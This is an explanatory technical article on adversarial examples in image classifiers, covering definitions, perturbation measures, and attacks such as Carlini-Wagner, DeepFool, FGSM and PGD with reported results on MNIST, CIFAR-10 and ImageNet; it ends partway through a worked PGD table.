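# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: attack results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and what they show about deep vision models

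## What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, the altered picture usually looks unchanged to a person, but the model's answer changes, for example from "cat" to "truck". Researchers first reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for studying adversarial examples: real attackers may exploit them, they show how badly a model can fail in the worst case, and they measure a gap between machine and human vision that ordinary accuracy figures do not capture.

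### From pixels to class scores

Most of the experiments concern convolutional neural networks. A computer represents a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. One layer applies many filters, and each filter produces its own map of sums, called a channel. An activation function then transforms every sum. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The next layer runs its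 filters over the whole stack of maps, so it responds to combinations of the earlier patterns. Pooling layers at intervals in the network shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block.

The layers near the end of the network are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer. The last of these layers has one unit per class, and its raw outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into class scores. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The class with the highest score is the model's prediction. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the computation as softmax(Fₙ(… F₂(F₁(x)))), where x is the image and each F is a layer.

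A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of channels or units in each layer. VGG-19 (2014) has a depth of 19, counting only convolutional and fully connected layers. Its first layers have 64 channels, and later ones have 128 and then 256. Depth and width can vary independently. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) describes two 22-layer networks, one with 384 channels at a stage where the other has 256. More depth does not reliably improve accuracy. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) matched the error rate of the 152-layer ResNet-152 with a much shallower network. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a 200-layer version of the original ResNet design misclassified 21.8% of ImageNet images, compared with 21.3% for the 152-layer version. Comparisons of the fragility of deep and shallow networks therefore have to account for width and accuracy as well.

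The loss measures how poor the class scores are, given the correct label. Cross-entropy, a common loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the correct class, so a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. During training, an algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. Doing the same calculation for the pixels, with the weights fixed, gives the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's gradient entry times its change. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by increasing pixel values with positive entries and decreasing those with negative entries.

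### The three datasets

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits to their writers, US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Each digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels and is centred in a 28 by 28 grey-scale image, which gives an input dimension of 784. The digits are easy to classify. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassifies about 0.8% of the test digits, and people recognise essentially all of them, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

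CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The test set contains 10,000 of the photographs. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input has 3,072 dimensions.

Results "on ImageNet" nearly always refer to a subset of the much larger ImageNet collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one label per image. Paid online workers voted on whether each photograph contained the object, and when the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels. Some classes are very similar (120 of them are dog breeds), so a wrong answer on ImageNet can be a much smaller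 mistake than one on CIFAR-10. The photographs vary in size, but the networks take a crop of fixed size. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) used the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 input values, 192 times as many as MNIST. The Inception networks take 299 by 299 pixels.

### One formal condition, three definitions

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) puts the usual condition compactly. Take an image x with d pixel values and correct label y, and a classifier f that outputs a score for each class k. An attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation δ such that

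arg maxₖ f(x + δ)ₖ ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in [0, 1]ᵈ.

An altered image is an adversarial example if the classifier gives its highest score to an incorrect class, the size of the change is at most ε, and every pixel value is valid.

The y in that formula is the label of the original image, and this is less innocent than it looks. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the condition rests on an assumption that small changes leave the true class alone. They add that papers differ over whether the classifier must have got the original right. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the variants into three. Write h for the classifier's answer, c for the true label, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. Then x′ is an adversarial example under

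- the prediction-change definition if h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the answer has changed;
- the error-region definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the new image;
- the corrupted-instance definition if h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer is wrong for the original label.

Suppose an attacker adds a stroke to a handwritten 1 so that any person would read it as a 7. If the classifier's label changes from 1 to 7, the new label is correct for the altered image, so the attack fails under the error-region definition but succeeds under the other two. If the label stays 1, the attack succeeds only under the error-region definition. Now suppose the classifier mislabeled the original 1 as a 7 and still does so after a harmless alteration. The altered image is not an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition, because the label is the same, but it is one under the other two, even though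 the attacker did not cause the error.

The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. The first is that the classifier labels the original correctly, so h(x) = c(x), which makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. The second is that the perturbation does not change the true label, so c(x′) = c(x), which makes the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that both conditions nearly hold in practice for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

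In theory, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied a toy problem in which each input is a string of random bits and the true label is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. The classifier has learned a similar rule with its own list of bits. If the learned list has 50 bits and the true list has 5, their formulas imply that an attacker must flip, on average, about 25 bits under the prediction-change definition and no more than 6 under the error-region definition. A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, however large the allowed change. It may still have many under the other two, because a large enough change alters the true label and the classifier correctly changes its prediction to match. A proof that adversarial examples are unavoidable may therefore hold under one definition but not another.

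Most experiments use the corrupted-instance definition because the dataset already supplies the original labels, which avoids relabeling thousands of altered images. Under this definition, the classifier's ordinary mistakes also count as adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner note that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, the easiest attack needs no change on 20% of the images. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this problem by computing the success rate of untargeted attacks only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

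### Errors of other kinds

Ordinary test errors involve no attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a 2015 network, misclassifies 23.9% of unaltered ImageNet validation images. This error rate measures how often the model fails on typical pictures, but not how small a change would make it misclassify the pictures it gets right.

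Random noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation and still be harmless, because nobody has fitted its direction to the model. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails on one random disturbance in a billion. A tester who tries a million disturbances has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker can use the gradient to search for one.

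Natural corruptions are distortions that occur in real images, such as blur, fog, snow, sensor noise and compression artefacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test set with 15 types at five levels of severity, many of them plainly visible, and applied the same ones to every network. They measure average performance over these corruptions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation within a small budget, tailored to one classifier. Robustness to corruptions does not guarantee adversarial robustness, since a defence that attackers had already broken still made a network noticeably more stable under common disturbances.

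Networks also label some meaningless images with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates a population of images and keeps those with the highest class scores. Within 50 generations, it produced static that an MNIST network classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, only 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image at 99% confidence or more, and the median confidence was about 22%. Images made of repeating patterns reached a median of 88% in 5,000 generations. The paper calls all of these "fooling images". They expose a real failure, but they fall outside the definitions above because they have no original image to measure a perturbation from and no correct label to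 miss.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues ask that claims of robustness come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that nobody can properly test such a claim without one.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class, which is at least as hard, and how much harder depends on the class. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. On ImageNet, they estimate the easiest and hardest from a sample of 100 classes to save computing time.

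In describing the attacker's capabilities, Dong and colleagues distinguish two problems. One is to find the perturbation within a fixed budget ε that raises the loss most. The other is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Neither can usually be solved exactly for a deep network, so attacks find approximate solutions. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example of that size exists, but one may still exist when an attack fails.

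Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights, the input gradient and the details of any defence. Black-box attackers lack these. Some query the model and see its class scores, some see only the winning class, and some never query it but attack a substitute model they trained themselves, hoping the perturbation will transfer. Tests still usually assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. A model that withstands a strong white-box attack should also withstand a black-box one, but withstanding a black-box attack doesn't imply that it would withstand a white-box one.

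### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers commonly use three measures of the size of a change, all computed from the differences between the altered and original pixel values. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest single difference. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 by all three measures. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of these measures matches what people notice.

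Most work fixes an L-infinity or an L2 budget, and the two relate to each other through the input dimension n. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the L2 size is greatest when every value moves by exactly ε, and it then equals ε × √n. For budgets that are common on the three datasets this gives:

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Input dimension n | √n | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
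| MNIST | 0.3 | 784 | 28 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 150,528 | 388 | 6.09 |

The ranking of the datasets by attack budget depends on how the change to the image is measured. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice the ImageNet budget in L-infinity, but the ImageNet budget allows a change 3.5 times as large in L2. The MNIST budget is 19 times the ImageNet budget in L-infinity and 1.4 times in L2. A model that keeps 60% accuracy at one dataset's usual budget is therefore not necessarily more robust than a model that keeps 40% at another's.

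Quoting every budget in L2 does not fix this. An L2 budget of 1.74, spread evenly, changes each value in an ImageNet crop by little more than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, but changes each pixel of an MNIST digit by about 16/255. An attacker could instead use the same budget to switch three pixel values from 0 to 1, which an L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who compare images of different resolutions, divide the squared L2 size by n to get an average squared change per pixel value. This removes the effect of having more pixels, but it doesn't determine how large an average change is fair for a digit compared with a photograph. Budgets vary even on a single dataset. Several of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested were meant to withstand 16/255, four times the budget in the table.

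## The smallest change that flips a prediction

Every possible image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces between regions are its decision boundaries. The minimum perturbation of an image is the distance from its point to the nearest boundary, and a classifier is fragile if its boundaries lie close to ordinary images. Attacks only approximate this minimum, so the average distances that researchers report are upper bounds, which better attacks can lower.

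### Two attacks from 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, attacked security filters that classify files as malicious or legitimate by the sign of a score g(x). Their attacker starts from a malicious file and lowers g by gradient descent, returning to the edge of the permitted region whenever the total change exceeds a maximum distance. They looked for the most confident error within that distance, because a defender could defeat an attack that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library, adapts their example with MNIST digits, in which a linear classifier has learned to tell 3s from 7s and the descent alters a 3 until the classifier labels it a 7. The change at the first crossing approximates the minimum perturbation.

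Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went after that minimum directly. For an image x with m pixel values and a target class l, they posed the problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r in [0, 1]ᵐ.

The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly because a label jumps from one class to another and has no gradient to follow. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" replaces it with the loss for the target class and minimises c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), where x is the image, r is the change to it and l is the target label. The method uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, and searches over the constant c for the closest image that receives the target label.

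"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the L2 size divided by √n. Two small networks that made no errors on the MNIST training digits misclassified all of them after average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 (the second is an L2 size of 1.8). Three linear classifiers needed average distortions of 0.062, 0.10 and 0.14, and the one that needed the most was also the least accurate, with 20% of test digits wrong. On ImageNet, an attack on AlexNet using 64 photographs needed an average distortion of 0.0065, about a tenth of the figures for the two MNIST networks. In the printed examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to make them.

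### The distance to a flat boundary

For a two-class linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, where the sign of the score determines the label, the shortest distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A change r alters the score by w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). A change of a given length has the most effect when it is parallel to w, where it moves the score by ‖w‖ times its length. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖².

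Suppose an image has two pixels, with weights w = (3, 4) and score f(x) = 1. The length of w is 5, so the distance to the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2. The smallest change is −(3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16), which lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and puts the image exactly on the boundary. The smallest change is different under other measures of size. Under L-infinity, it lowers both pixels by 1/7, or about 0.143. If only one pixel may change, it lowers the second, which has the larger weight, by 0.25.

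With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each other class. The distance to each boundary is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The closest boundary can therefore belong to a class other than the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 0.5 and that length is 1, its boundary is 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 2 with a length of 10 has a boundary 0.2 away.

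A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so the formula is only approximate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies it repeatedly. The attack treats the network as linear around the current image, using the gradients of the class scores as weights, and steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until the label changes.

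For example, the boundary of f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.25 is a circle of radius 0.5, and the point (0.6, 0.8) lies 0.5 outside it. At that point the score is 0.75 and the gradient is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2, so DeepFool's first step has length 0.75/2 = 0.375. The next two steps have lengths 0.1125 and 0.0123. The three steps cover 0.4998 of the true 0.5, and DeepFool then stretches the total by 2% to cross the boundary. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three steps. Their perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the 2013 attack, and on a small MNIST network DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with over 4 seconds for the earlier attack. However, DeepFool always steps toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, which does not guarantee the shortest route when the boundary is curved.

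### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the form of the 2013 problem and looked for a better substitute for the condition on the label. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ in [0, 1]ⁿ,

where f is a margin computed from the logits Z, and t is the target class:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If "cat" has the highest other logit at 9 and the target "truck" has 4, the difference is 5, and it falls to 0 when the two logits are equal. If κ is 0, f stops falling at that point, and the total can then shrink only if the perturbation does. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit is κ above every other, which gives a more confident error but a larger perturbation.

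Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a random target for 100% of MNIST digits when they computed the margin from logits, but for only 44% to 74% when they computed the same kind of margin from softmax scores, depending on how they kept pixel values valid. For a confidently classified image, the target's softmax score barely changes near the original, so c must be enormous before the attack changes the image at all. Closer to the boundary, the score changes steeply, and the same c then far outweighs the distance term.

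Even with logits, c needs tuning. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations than necessary. The best choice is usually the smallest c that works, which the attack finds by binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. To compare the possible forms of f, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They also rounded the finished images to the 256 brightness levels that an ordinary file can store, and counted only attacks that still worked afterwards.

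The L2 version uses the squared L2 size as its distance term. The other two measures need a detour, because gradient descent handles them badly:

- L0 does not change smoothly, so the attack runs the L2 version, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, restores it to its original value and bars it from further change. It repeats this until the L2 version fails on the pixels that remain.
- L-infinity depends only on the largest change, so descent shrinks one pixel's change while another grows past it. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it.

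Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 images from each dataset. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 99.5% and 80%, and for ImageNet they used Inception v3. The table gives the mean size of the perturbations.

| Dataset | Target class | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L-infinity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 8.5 | 1.36 | 0.13 | 100% |
| MNIST | random | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 | 100% |
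| MNIST | hardest | 33 | 2.60 | 0.23 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 5.9 | 0.17 | 0.0092 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 24 | 0.51 | 0.019 | 100% |
| ImageNet | easiest | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 | 100% |
| ImageNet | random | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 | 100% |
| ImageNet | hardest | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.01 | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 averages for the easiest target are somewhat too low, because images the network already misclassified count as zero. The ImageNet sample contains only images the network classified correctly.

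These attacks can change an image as much as they need to, so a 100% success rate means little without the distance between the original and altered images. That distance depends heavily on the attack. When Carlini and Wagner ran DeepFool on the same networks, its average L2 distances were 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the better attack cut the estimated distance to a fifth of DeepFool's on the same network.

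The L-infinity changes on ImageNet are close to the smallest an image file can record. For the easiest target, the average was 0.004, or about one brightness level (1/255). Carlini and Wagner report that they could obtain any desired label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. Their averages support this for the easiest target, but the average for a random target was 0.006, or about one and a half levels, so many images must have needed changes of two levels or more.

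### Changing a single pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel, but by any amount. Their attack needs only the class scores. It starts with 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour, and combines them at random into 400 new ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it raises the target class's score more or, on ImageNet, if it lowers the correct class's score more. This repeats for up to 100 rounds.

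Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack succeeded on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the original CIFAR-10 test images for three networks. Their higher figures, from 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a Kaggle version of the test set, in which many images had already been blurred, rotated or given bad pixels. They also describe the attack on the original images as more limited. On ImageNet, they fooled AlexNet on 16% of images. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later study, counts only attacks on correctly classified images.

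A success rate of about one in three for one-pixel attacks is consistent with the Carlini-Wagner results, where the easiest target on CIFAR-10 took about six pixels on average. Most images need more than one changed pixel. The one-pixel attack shows how much a network's prediction can depend on a tiny part of the image, but it provides little evidence about invisible changes because the altered pixel is often easy to see.

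### How much random noise it takes

Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on MNIST. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits in the two small networks, although the adversarial perturbations for those networks were only about 0.06 in size. At 0.3, the noise caused errors on 4% to 5% of the digits. At 1.0, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

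The flat boundary explains most of this. Only the part of a change that points along w moves the score. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction, so random noise must be about √d times as large as the minimum perturbation to flip the prediction. This factor ranges from 28 for MNIST to 388 for ImageNet. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d scaling also holds approximately for curved boundaries, as long as the curvature is small.

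Fawzi and colleagues tested a more general form of the result, in which the attacker searches for the smallest perturbation within m randomly chosen directions. The theory predicts that this perturbation will be √(d/m) times as large as the minimum, or 10 times when m is 1% of d. On four networks covering all three datasets, with 1,000 images for each, they found between 10.4 and 11 times. They did not measure the average for a single random direction, where the full factor of √d applies, but illustrated that case with one photograph of a cauliflower.

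An attacker who controls only a few directions can therefore still fool a network. For example, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

A nearly flat boundary is enough to explain adversarial examples. Everything just beyond it gets the wrong label, and random noise rarely gets there because most directions run almost parallel to the boundary. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had instead suggested that adversarial examples form extremely rare pockets scattered close to almost every image, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers.

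### Why digits need larger changes

The next table gives the average distances for the three datasets. The Carlini-Wagner figures are L2 distances for a random target, converted to a root-mean-square change per pixel value. The DeepFool figures are L2 distances divided by the image's L2 norm, so they can be compared only with others in the same row.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
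| Szegedy and colleagues | 0.058 to 0.14 | not tested | 0.0065 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.063 | 0.0060 | 0.0019 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (relative) | 0.11 to 0.20 | 0.023 to 0.030 | 0.0019 to 0.0027 |

All three attacks rank the datasets in the same order. By the Carlini-Wagner figures, flipping the prediction for an MNIST digit takes about ten times as much change per pixel value as for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and over thirty times as much as for an ImageNet one. Carlini and Wagner warn that results for different models are not directly comparable, and several things differ at once between these datasets and models.

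Network design is probably not the main reason the distances differ between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner used the same sequence of layers for both datasets, though the layers were somewhat wider for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, linear classifiers, small fully connected networks and a convolutional network all gave distances between 0.058 and 0.14.

Image size explains part of the gap, because the same L2 distance means a smaller average change per value in a larger image. Between MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the difference in size would only halve that change.

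The changes needed on ImageNet are small partly because the attacker has 999 wrong classes to choose from, and one of them is likely to be very close to the image. If the attacker has to reach the hardest class, the average L2 size of the change on ImageNet rises to 2.22, not far below the 2.60 on MNIST. The number of classes can't explain the small changes on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes like MNIST.

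The remaining explanation is the images themselves. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background, and one digit differs from another by whole strokes. A classifier can separate them without reacting strongly to small changes in brightness, so in the linear formula a large lead is divided by a small gradient. Cats and dogs differ in finer ways, so a network that tells them apart has to respond more strongly to small differences. The CIFAR-10 network also misclassified a fifth of its test images, which suggests that many of the images it got right lay near a boundary. None of these papers tests this explanation directly, but the MNIST perturbations come close to real changes of digit. The L2 size of 1.76 for a random target is about what it takes to turn three black pixels white. Turning a 7 into a 6 produced one of the few visible L2 changes in the Carlini-Wagner examples, and Moosavi-Dezfooli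 and colleagues suggest that enlarged DeepFool perturbations can really turn one digit into another.

### Minimum distances since then

All of these averages come from undefended networks published between 2012 and 2017. Later work on such networks has confirmed their scale. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a rerun of the L-BFGS attack, with mean distortions of 0.089 on an MNIST network of the same design as one from 2013 and 0.0107 on VGG16, an ImageNet network from 2014. The MNIST figure is about a third larger than the original 0.065. The attack only approximates the minimum, so two runs can miss it by different amounts.

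Researchers now measure minimum distances mainly on networks trained to resist attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. It used seven attacks, which did not include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. Its largest combination of attacks takes 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image, compared with about 400,000 for the older method's 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps.

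Pooling also partly shows how far an attack is from the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues score each combination of attacks against the best results of the whole pool, and a score of 100% means that the combination matches those results at every perturbation size. On the 13 models that they had not used to select attacks, the largest L2 combination scored between 98.4% and 99.95%. The pool contains only known attacks, so a new one could still lower every distance. Scionis and colleagues report the distances as a curve instead of a single average. For each size ε, the curve shows the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which no attack found a perturbation of size ε or less.

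## Accuracy under a fixed budget, and why it is hard to measure

Most papers report robust accuracy instead of minimum distances. They fix a budget ε, attack every test image within it, and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly.

Strictly, an image is robust only if no perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify it. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they count the images on which every attack they run fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the resulting accuracy, like the measured distances, is an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

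Some papers give an attack success rate instead. For untargeted attacks, the conversion is

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

If a model classifies 95% of test images correctly and an attack succeeds on 98% of those, its robust accuracy is 95% × (1 − 0.98) = 1.9%. This formula assumes that images the model already got wrong stay wrong. It does not work for targeted attacks as Dong and colleagues score them, because they divide by all test images and count only those the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. An image assigned to a different wrong class counts as a failed attack, even though the model has misclassified it.

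Anyone who tests a model with several attacks should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another on images 41 to 100. The model has 40% accuracy under each attack, but 0% against an attacker who can use both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend reporting this worst case.

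Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks on 16 models and found that which of two defences was more robust could change with the budget, and also with the number of steps the attack took.

### One gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation per image:

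x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the input gradient. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1, −1 or 0, so each pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss. With gradient entries (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by roughly 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. If the loss were exactly linear, no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget would raise it more.

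For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM is the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

On all ten MNIST digits, a linear softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9% under the same budget of 0.25. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This budget is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

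On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% with a budget of 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this budget is not a tenth of the brightness range and can't be compared directly with the usual 8/255.

FGSM does less well on ImageNet. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran it on all 50,000 validation images against Inception v3. The smallest budgets halved the network's accuracy, but larger ones reduced it little further until about 32/255. Accuracy approached zero only near 128/255, where people could not recognise the pictures either. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports FGSM error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The gradient gives the slope only at the original image, so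 a long step can overshoot the point where the loss is highest.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and repeat. The basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* changes each pixel value by one brightness level (1/255) per step and clips the result to within ε of the original. With a budget of ε = 16/255, it takes 20 steps.

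The same paper has a variant that lowers the loss for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, instead of raising the loss for the correct class. It was meant to produce more interesting errors than confusing two similar ImageNet classes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adds a random starting point inside the budget. Each step is

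xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point the attacker is allowed to use. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection treats each value separately. A value that has moved more than ε goes back to the edge of its range, and a value above 1 or below 0 goes back to 1 or 0. Under an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

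Here is a small run by hand. The image has three values, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.95), and the budget is 0.10, so the values may range over 0.40 to 0.60, 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.85 to 1.00. The model has two classes, and the logit of the correct class minus the other logit is

s(x) = 40(x₁ − 0.54)² + x₂ − x₃ + 0.85.

The answer is correct while s is positive, and the loss rises as s falls. At the original image, s is 0.164. To lower s, the attacker should move x₁ towards 0.54, lower x₂ and raise x₃.

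FGSM changes all three values by the full amount, which gives (0.60, 0.10, 1.00) after clipping. The first value overshoots 0.54, and s is still 0.094, so the attack fails. PGD with a step size of 0.05 and a random start goes as follows.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.47, 0.26, 0.93) | 0.376 |
| 1 | (0.52, 0.21, 0.98) | (0.52, 0.21, 0.98) | 0.096 |
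| 2 | (0.57, 0.16, 1.03) | (0.57, 0.16, 1.00) | 0.046 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.11, 1.05) | (0.52, 0.11, 1.00) | −0.024 |
| 4 | (0.57, 0.06, 1.05) | (0.57, 0.10, 1.00) | −0.014 |

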